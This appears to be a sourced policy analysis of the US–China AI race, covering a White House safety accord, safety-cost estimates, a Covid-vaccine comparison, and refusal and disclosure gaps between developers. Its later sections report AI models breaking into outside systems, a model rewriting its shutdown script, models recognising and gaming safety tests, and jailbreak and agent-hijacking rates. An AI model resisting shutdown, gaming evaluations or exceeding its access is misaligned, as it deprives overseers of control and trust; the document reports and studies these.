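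Bessent was firmer about responsibility after harm occurs; his view was that the government should not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Sacks also mentioned liability, suggesting that the companies wanted to slow down partly because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to large claims.

Keeping companies liable for harm holds them accountable without delaying a careful company's releases. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent disasters whose damages would exceed its assets.

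None of these officials argued that a lead would give developers time for safety work, which is the better version of the safer-hands argument. Trump came closest. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports him as saying that winning would help to address the risks, but not as explaining how. "Whoever wins AI wins" and "nothing else would matter" express enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Someone who reasons this way has no particular point at which to stop racing and use the lead for safety work. The statements therefore support Rendall and colleagues' doubt that this administration would do so.

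In September 2026, the officials were refusing new safety requirements, but they did not remove any. It is hard to know how much competition with China contributed to their refusal. Superville and Tang note that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed in Congress over the years, so Congress might not have acted even without a foreign rival. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) adds that the AI industry had used the China argument for years to avoid regulation.

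Competition also did not stop the administration from discussing safety with China. On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). It includes exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release but does not commit either country to slowing development. If China adopted similar tests, American officials could no longer argue that testing put only their own companies at a disadvantage.

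Chinese distrust makes a coordinated slowdown harder. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw both the calls for a slowdown and the official refusals as attempts to preserve American dominance. One, Ma Jihua, predicted that every company would want the others to slow down while it continued.

### The White House accord

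On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

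1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
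4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

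The accord has no penalties. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, an accord of this kind makes a race less dangerous without slowing it.

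Under the third layer, each company finds its own auditor to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve controls that work as the company designed them but are too weak for the danger. None of the layers requires a company to delay a release while it fixes a problem.

Much also depends on whether executives listen to safety warnings. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer can't help much if the company's leaders overrule it. A strong board committee might help, since it could hear the warning without relying on executives to pass it on.

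Still, the accord covers training as well as deployment, so in principle it applies to the internal use of unreleased models, where OpenAI's July incident began. It also followed a series of such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. As with OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, visible failures seem to have led to more oversight than any argument about future risk had.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members.

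| Measure | Who has to comply | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Incident reports to the state, normally within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incident reports to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| CAISI testing | Companies that sign an agreement | Tests by government staff | None |
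| White House accord | Six signatories | Auditor that each company chooses | None |

US oversight was therefore broader at the end of September 2026 than in early 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, but it expanded through disclosure and voluntary checks. No measure in the table limits the speed of development, and the RAISE Act lost the one provision that would have kept a dangerous model off the market.

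### Scott Alexander's estimate of what safety costs

Johnson's claim that regulation would lose the race depends on how much regulation would slow American companies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to work this out in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He agrees that the United States should win, but thinks safety rules of the kind under discussion would make almost no difference. His calculation goes as follows:

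1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal ask large companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.
3. METR and Apollo Research, which already do such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might have to spend $25 million.
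4. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost at most.
5. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%.
6. The next set of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a training run 1/1.02 times as large. The tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8-fold.

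Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed sales of its advanced chips.

He therefore finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including Sacks, also want to relax the limits on chip sales. On 8 December 2025, three days before signing the order against state AI laws, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is less powerful than the chip behind the twofold projection, so the effect would be smaller and depend on how many China bought. But an administration whose top priority was keeping the lead would be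 unlikely to have started by attacking rules that cost 1%.

Alexander does think that some regulation could help China. He describes China's strategy as accepting somewhat weaker models and overtaking the United States in applying them in factories, drones and public services. Laws like Colorado's burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, and a lead in computing power does not make up for that burden. Frontier safety rules, by contrast, apply to a few very rich developers.

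He even doubts that safety rules would reduce the American lead at all. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which may also hinder Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. American rules might strengthen the Chinese officials who want more caution. And a small rule that prevented an accident could spare the industry a much harsher reaction to it. These effects are plausible, but he doesn't estimate their size.

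### Testing the estimate

Alexander's figures are rough. He guessed the budgets of METR and Apollo, and GPT-6 had not come out when he estimated its cost. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, $25 million of testing would be 1% of that instead of 0.1%.

But errors of this size are too small to make the China argument work. Alexander considers a case with ten rules that each add 10% to training costs. Together they would double those costs and reduce the advantage to fivefold, which could matter in a close race but would still do less harm than the chip sales.

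His figures also allow a conversion into time. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and equal ratios of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, the lead is 12 to 24 months multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the advantage:

| Case | US computing advantage | Loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1-fold | 2 to 4 weeks |
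| A quarter of computing power goes to safety research | 7.5-fold | 1.5 to 3 months |
| Safety rules double costs | 5-fold | 3.6 to 7 months |
| Advanced chip sales to China | 2-fold | 8 to 17 months |

The starting point looks too generous, because Epoch AI measured an average lag of only four months in 2026. Chinese developers may be making up for having fewer chips by copying American models or other means. If a tenfold advantage produces a lead of only four months, a 2% cost shortens that lead by about a day.

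However, delay matters more when the lead is shorter. A one-month delay uses up a quarter of a four-month lead but only 4% to 8% of a one- to two-year lead. Alexander's 1% figure counts delay only as a monetary cost, but a developer can't always make up lost time by spending more. For example, OpenAI's testers complained of short deadlines, which a larger budget would not have extended.

How much testing slows a company down depends on whether other development continues during the tests. If a company tests each finished model for a month while it trains the next one, its customers get each model a month later, but research continues and the delay doesn't accumulate. If all development stops for testing one month in every four, the company makes three months of progress every four months, and a rival moving at full speed would erase a four-month lead in 16 months. SB 53 and the RAISE Act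 don't require either kind of delay.

The estimate doesn't cover a real slowdown. Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it, and a long pause by the United States alone would use up its lead however little the tests cost. Trump and Johnson therefore have a serious point against a unilateral moratorium, which was part of what reporters asked them about. Their case against compulsory testing, audits and incident reports is much weaker, and Johnson doesn't distinguish these measures from a moratorium when he favors self-regulation.

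For rules that burden developers this little, the self-undermining argument fails at its fourth step, because the careful side can race without dropping them to gain speed. A law would also affect all American developers about equally, so none would lose ground to another by complying. If a government drops such rules anyway, the need to beat China is a poor excuse.

But rules that demand little of developers provide only some kinds of safety. They can reveal that a model is dangerous, but the developer still has to spend weeks or months fixing it. Even reserving a quarter of all computing power for safety research would reduce the lead less than selling China advanced chips would. Time is harder to spare than computing power, and racing conflicts most with safety when safety work can't proceed alongside development.

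## Covid-19 vaccines in 2020: a race in which testing was kept

In 2020 several countries raced to produce a Covid-19 vaccine, and in the United States much of the safety work proceeded alongside development. New vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. American regulators authorised one in under a year but still required a large trial, so racing does not always lead people to abandon safety testing.

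A vaccine normally goes through three phases of testing in people. In phase 1, researchers check for obvious harm in a small group, usually fewer than 100 people. In phase 2, they give the vaccine to up to a few hundred. In phase 3, they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fall ill. Phase 3 is the most expensive phase and the most tempting to skip.

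### Russia and China went early

On 11 August 2020 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had a vaccine, Sputnik V, ready for the general public. The registered trial had tested it on 38 people and phase 3 had not begun, according to Science News' *Here’s what we know about Russia’s unverified coronavirus vaccine*. A Moscow association of clinical-trial organisations urged the health minister to wait for phase 3 data. The phase 3 trial began on 7 September and aimed to recruit 40,000 people, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*.

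China allowed limited use of vaccines while their trials were running. In June its military received permission to give soldiers a vaccine made by CanSino, as McGregor reported in *China's military approves coronavirus vaccine for its own use* (2020). Emergency use for medical workers, border staff and other priority groups began on 22 July, according to *Willingness to receive future COVID-19 vaccines following the COVID-19 epidemic in Shanghai*. By September a subsidiary of the state-owned company Sinopharm had vaccinated 350,000 people outside its trials, which had about 40,000 participants. The Los Angeles Times' *China pushes emergency use of COVID-19 vaccine despite concerns* (2020) quoted a health official as saying the vaccines were safe but "their efficacy is yet to be determined".

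| Country | First use outside trials | Large trial at that point | Efficacy in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Registered 11 August | Not begun | 91.6% |
| China | Soldiers from June, priority groups from July | Unfinished | 79% (Sinopharm, interim) |
| United States | Authorised 11 December | 44,000 people, median of two months' follow-up | About 95% (Pfizer) |

Sputnik V turned out to work. In the phase 3 results summarised in *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people caught Covid-19 (one in 935), against 62 of 4,902 in the placebo group (one in 79). According to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*, some scientists doubted the data from the earlier trials, where they saw signs of duplicated results. But Russia's shortcut led to no known disaster. Shortening the tests of an AI system likewise raises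 the chance of missing a fault, but the system may not have one.

### Where the American speed came from

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. It supported six vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, describes how the companies saved time:

1. They reused earlier work. Each vaccine was based on a technology that its maker had already studied, so some of the safety data existed before the pandemic. Moderna and government scientists settled the genetic sequence for their vaccine on 13 January, two days after China shared the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.
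2. They overlapped the trials. Every company collected early safety data from a small group before it began phase 3, but none waited for phase 1 to finish. One company, which might normally have spent six months reviewing phase 2 data, took three weeks.
3. They manufactured doses during the trials. If a vaccine failed, its maker would have to throw them away.
4. The government took on much of the financial risk. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, spread over three technologies in case one of them failed.

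The last point applies only partly to Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first. Its chief executive wrote in *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* that the company had invested in manufacturing at its own risk. But it had a guaranteed customer, because the government had agreed to pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses once the vaccine worked, as *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains.

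Two companies told GAO that developers usually finish one step before starting the next, partly to limit their financial losses, since each step shows whether the next is worth paying for. The usual schedule therefore protects investors as well as patients, and a government can shorten it by accepting the risk of wasting money.

The companies did drop or postpone some precautions. At least half of them started phase 1 before completing certain animal studies, and one did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose. The regulator accepted about two months of safety data, while an application for a full licence typically includes at least six.

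### The fight over two months of follow-up

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a vaccine can be used in the United States, told manufacturers in the summer of 2020 what it would want before an emergency authorisation. At least half the participants in a Phase 3 trial had to be followed for at least two months after their final dose, because most side effects appear within about six weeks. The vaccine had to be at least 50% effective. GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited Covid-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reported that the FDA also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group.

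Pfizer's phase 3 trial had begun only in late July, and its two doses were three weeks apart. The follow-up rule therefore made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely, and President Trump wanted a vaccine by then. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, later reconstructed the dispute from officials' messages and an interview with the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn:

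- In mid-September, officials at the health department and the White House, including chief of staff Mark Meadows, questioned or objected to the two-month period. Hahn refused to change it, arguing that the press would find out and that public confidence would fall further.
- On 23 September, Trump called the rule "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.
- On 6 October, the FDA published the requirement anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say that the formal guidance could go out.

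Two unnamed officials told reporters at the time that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. Their account is hard to reconcile with a 29 September email in which the FDA's head of vaccines complained that the uncertainty was doing more damage than a decision either way would.

The manufacturers had meanwhile made it harder for the White House to hurry them. Dyer (2020) reported that the chief executives of nine companies promised on 8 September to apply to regulators only after a phase 3 trial had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. Most of them gave up little by promising this, since only three companies had started such a trial in the United States. They could also still apply on early results, before a trial's scheduled end.

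Pfizer had more to lose by waiting, because an early authorisation could have been worth billions of dollars and Bourla had said that the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. More than 60 health experts warned him that applying too soon would "severely erode public trust", according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In October he announced that Pfizer would wait for the safety data, which he expected in the third week of November (Medical Xpress, 2020). On his timetable, the rule delayed Pfizer's application by about three weeks.

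Three weeks is a serious delay in a pandemic, and some researchers thought that even phase 3 took too long. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing phase 3 with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* recounts that they hoped to save months and thousands of lives. Others thought the FDA was asking for too little. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that one FDA adviser asked whether two months was too short, since the World Health Organization recommended three.

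Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn to his office the same day. On the evening of 10 December, Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead. Meadows still telephoned the next day to demand a quick authorisation, and made a remark that Hahn thought might be a threat to his job. The FDA authorised the vaccine that day, but because it had already decided to, the call could have saved hours at most.

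### Why the FDA could hold out

The FDA resisted pressure less well on other Covid-19 products. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine based on small studies, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug probably didn't work and could harm the heart, according to PBS's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*. On 22 August, Trump accused the agency of stalling. The next day it authorised convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, and Hahn exaggerated its benefits so badly that he had to apologise.

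The FDA had the legal power to refuse in all these cases, so that power can't be the whole explanation. Four conditions together seem to have protected the vaccine trials:

1. **A regulator could refuse authorisation.** Without it, a company could not put its vaccine into general use. The FDA's independence was limited, though, and Hahn later told the House panel that the government should consider separating the agency from the health department.
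2. **Everyone knew the test in advance.** The FDA had told the companies about the follow-up period while they were designing their trials. The government also used similar trial designs for the different vaccines, as *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes, and independent boards checked the results at points fixed beforehand. A late change to the rules would have been obvious.
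3. **Money could buy speed.** The government could pay for factories and parallel trials, so it didn't have to choose between a fast vaccine and a phase 3 trial.
4. **The public could say no.** Healthy people had to volunteer for an injection, and a vaccine that they didn't trust would have been of little use to Trump or to Pfizer.

The race was also less hostile than an AI race might be. A country that came second could still use its vaccine or buy the winner's, and the United States was paying for several vaccines at once. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, enmity was low. Much of the pressure on the FDA came from an American election rather than from Russia or China. The vaccine race therefore shows that racing doesn't always destroy care, but not that care would survive a race in which each side feared permanent domination by the other.

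### What AI lacks

GAO and the House panel were studying vaccines, so the comparison with AI here is an interpretation and not one of their findings.

Vaccines differ from AI models most in how well they can be tested. A phase 3 trial measures what people care about, which is how many vaccinated people fall ill, and the FDA could set a minimum efficacy of 50% before anyone knew the results. There is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and no agreed pass mark. Frontier models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a vaccine can't do. A regulator that demanded two months of testing for every model could enforce the delay, but it would not know how much safer the delay had made the model. Tests for some specific dangers, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, come closer to the kind of test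 the FDA had.

None of the American oversight measures described earlier gives a government body the power to block a release. In both the White House accord and the vaccine makers' pledge, competitors promised to meet a common standard. But the vaccine makers promised to satisfy a regulator that could reject their products, whereas the AI companies choose their own auditors.

Governments could copy some of the financial arrangements by promising to buy a model only if it passed outside tests, or by compensating a developer whose model failed. But if Alexander's estimate of the cost of training GPT-6 is about right, compensation for one failed model could exceed everything the United States had committed to Covid-19 vaccines by the end of 2020.

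Running steps in parallel is also riskier with AI. Vaccine doses can stay in a freezer until researchers finish a trial, but a developer that trains its next model while testing the last one may be building something more dangerous before it understands the model it already has.

Public distrust is also a weaker protection with AI than with vaccines. People who refuse a vaccine avoid its side effects, but an AI model can harm people who refuse to use it. Customers may also prefer a risky model if it is more useful and most of the danger falls on other people.

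Vaccine regulators can also learn from small numbers of injuries after release. By January 2021, American monitors had found 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. If half of the 44,000 people in its trial received two doses each, that rate implies about half a case among them, so the trial could easily have missed the problem. The FDA added a warning and vaccination continued. Some AI failures will also be small enough to correct after release, but a regulator can't rely on that if the first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

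AI can also cause harm before it is released. American drug law has a useful precedent for earlier checks. Before the first human trial, a company must give the FDA evidence that its product is reasonably safe to test, and the agency has 30 days to object. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer gives a new model access to its internal systems or lets it act with little supervision. A regulator that could only block releases would have had no authority over the unreleased OpenAI model that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

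## The measured safety gap between US and Chinese developers

The safer-hands argument assumes that a disaster is more likely if a Chinese developer builds powerful AI first. Nobody has measured that difference directly. Evaluators have found that American models usually refuse dangerous requests more often than Chinese models do, and researchers have found that Chinese companies have published very few safety results. But the results differ widely among Chinese companies, and practice in China was changing quickly by the end of 2026.

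### How often models refuse

The best-known figures come from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

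CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions while they worked on other tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on frontier American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Some comes from an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic, which cites the assessment, isn't neutral either, because it competes with Chinese developers.

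DeepSeek's next generation also did badly. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request. But attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a publicly known weakness.

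Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes several tests of its model:

- **Malicious hacking requests.** CAISI made 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Exploit development.** CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It never refused.
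- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones.
- **Hijacking.** No public hijacking attack worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

Remler, in an August 2026 Just Security article, described the safeguards on Chinese models as consistently weak. This is a fair description of DeepSeek's safeguards but too sweeping to apply to GLM-5.2's.

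The comparison also favors the American models, because CAISI tested them with their makers' filters on and tested GLM-5.2 without filters. It did so because customers get the American models with those filters, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters. This is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could get hold of, but it is less useful for judging how carefully each company trained its model, since Z.ai's own online service might refuse more.

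The newest government test of a Moonshot model, run by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI in July 2026, covered only Kimi K3's hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer filters to see their full abilities, so the results show which models are better at hacking but not which are more likely to refuse.

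### What companies publish

Anthropic reports that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a larger count from October 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

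These numbers are very low, but they measure only what the companies published, and the companies may have run tests privately. The count also gives every release equal weight, including models from 2021 that were far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Because it covers only Chinese companies, it can't show how far they are behind American ones.

Disclosure has picked up since then. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, lists steps that Chinese companies had taken in the preceding weeks:

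- Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese developer to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its new flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

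Moonshot's step is the most informative, because the company gave up some capability in a model that was a contender for the lead among open-weight models. A company gives up much less by publishing a system card.

### Which side is closing the gap

The refusal tests used different models, requests and attacks, so treating their results as a trend would be misleading. They do suggest that the gap narrowed for Z.ai and hardly changed for DeepSeek. None of them shows American models refusing less than they used to.

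If the self-undermining argument is right, the gap should shrink because American developers become less careful. The limited narrowing seems to come mostly from Chinese developers becoming more careful. But this doesn't rule out American companies becoming less careful too. The evidence about OpenAI was about how long people had to test its models, and a company could shorten that time without making its models more willing to help criminals.

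A safer rival makes the world safer, but it also weakens the case for racing. In the invented example near the start, racing stopped being worthwhile once it raised the leader's own risk above about 16.7%. If the rival's risk is 20% instead of 30%, the total without racing is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%,

and the total with racing is 0.9*r* + 2%, where *r* is the leader's risk. Racing now stops being worthwhile once *r* passes about 13.3%. An American government that relied on the 2025 figures for DeepSeek would therefore overestimate how much care its own developers could afford to give up, if Chinese developers had improved in the meantime.

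### Refusing requests and staying under control

These refusal tests all concern misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the model helps. The safer-hands argument is mostly about a different danger, that a very capable model might act against the wishes of the people running it. A model can avoid one of these dangers and still pose the other. For example, a perfectly obedient model would help any criminal who asked, and one that refused every criminal might still deceive its developer.

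Tests for loss of control are newer and harder to interpret. In late November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the rate as 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The difference matters because the guardrails don't come with the downloaded weights. These figures can't show a gap between countries unless someone runs the same test on American models.

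Models may also behave well in safety tests because they recognise that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

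METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied companies' internal controls and assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No Chinese company took part, so there is no measurement comparing how well US and Chinese developers could control a misaligned model, which is the question that matters most to the safer-hands argument. American developers may well be better at it, but refusal rates and publication counts can't establish that.

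### Why open release changes the risk

Most of the Chinese models in these tests are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

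Whether an open-weight model refuses 6% or 92% of malicious requests therefore hardly matters to a determined attacker. The risk depends on what the model can do and whether the developer releases its weights. The House report cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Z.ai's model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' leaders want to reduce American use of Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But AISI gave a similar warning in July. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its view that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" before the frontier hacking abilities of the time might become available without the same safeguards.

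Attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. They used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committees.

Whether developers release their models openly depends on business strategy as well as their attitude to safety, and practices in the two countries may be converging. Alibaba is keeping its strongest model closed, while Bessent wants more American open-source models to compete with China's. If American developers followed his advice with their most capable models, the race would directly reduce the American safety advantage, regardless of refusal rates.

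### How safe the safer side is

Anthropic has a better reputation for caution than most developers, so it is a good test of how safe the safer developers are. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models it had by mid-July, including some it had not released. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the previous rating. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

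In those incidents, testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude models then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such cases in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic, one of the more careful developers, therefore took about seven months to discover the January break-in.

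In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the low rating. Their best guess was that it was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

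This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it requested no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. With much more access, METR reached a similar conclusion about a different risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

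Safety that rests on models' limited capability weakens as developers race to make them more capable. With each new generation, Anthropic has to depend more on the safeguards and alignment methods that METR found unconvincing. A faster race would make this happen sooner without making the safeguards any better.

None of this shows that Chinese developers are safer. Anthropic let outsiders criticise its risk report and published its own failures, and a company that does neither can seem safer simply because outsiders know less about its problems. But Anthropic could be far ahead of every Chinese developer on safety and still not be safe enough for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

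### Whether American racing affects Chinese practice

American racing might push Chinese developers to cut corners on safety to keep up, but American warnings about dangerous models might make them more careful.

Thorbecke sees growing pressure for AI safety in China, partly from the debate abroad and increasingly from within the country. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government safety framework published in September added the risk of losing control of AI. She also suggests that the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike machines it can't control. This counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will ignore safety regardless of what others do.

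But her column is opinion, and it doesn't separate American influence from other possible causes. Chinese companies may have become more careful because their models became more dangerous, because regulators were watching, or because customers wanted reassurance. DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December, three days after Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and about a week after Concordia AI's shutdown test. The timing doesn't show whether either event prompted the policy.

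The policy itself contains a more direct link. DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with models that other developers have already released. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out the conditions for releasing a model's weights:

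| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier of closed models | Also needs an analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier of closed models | Also needs evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

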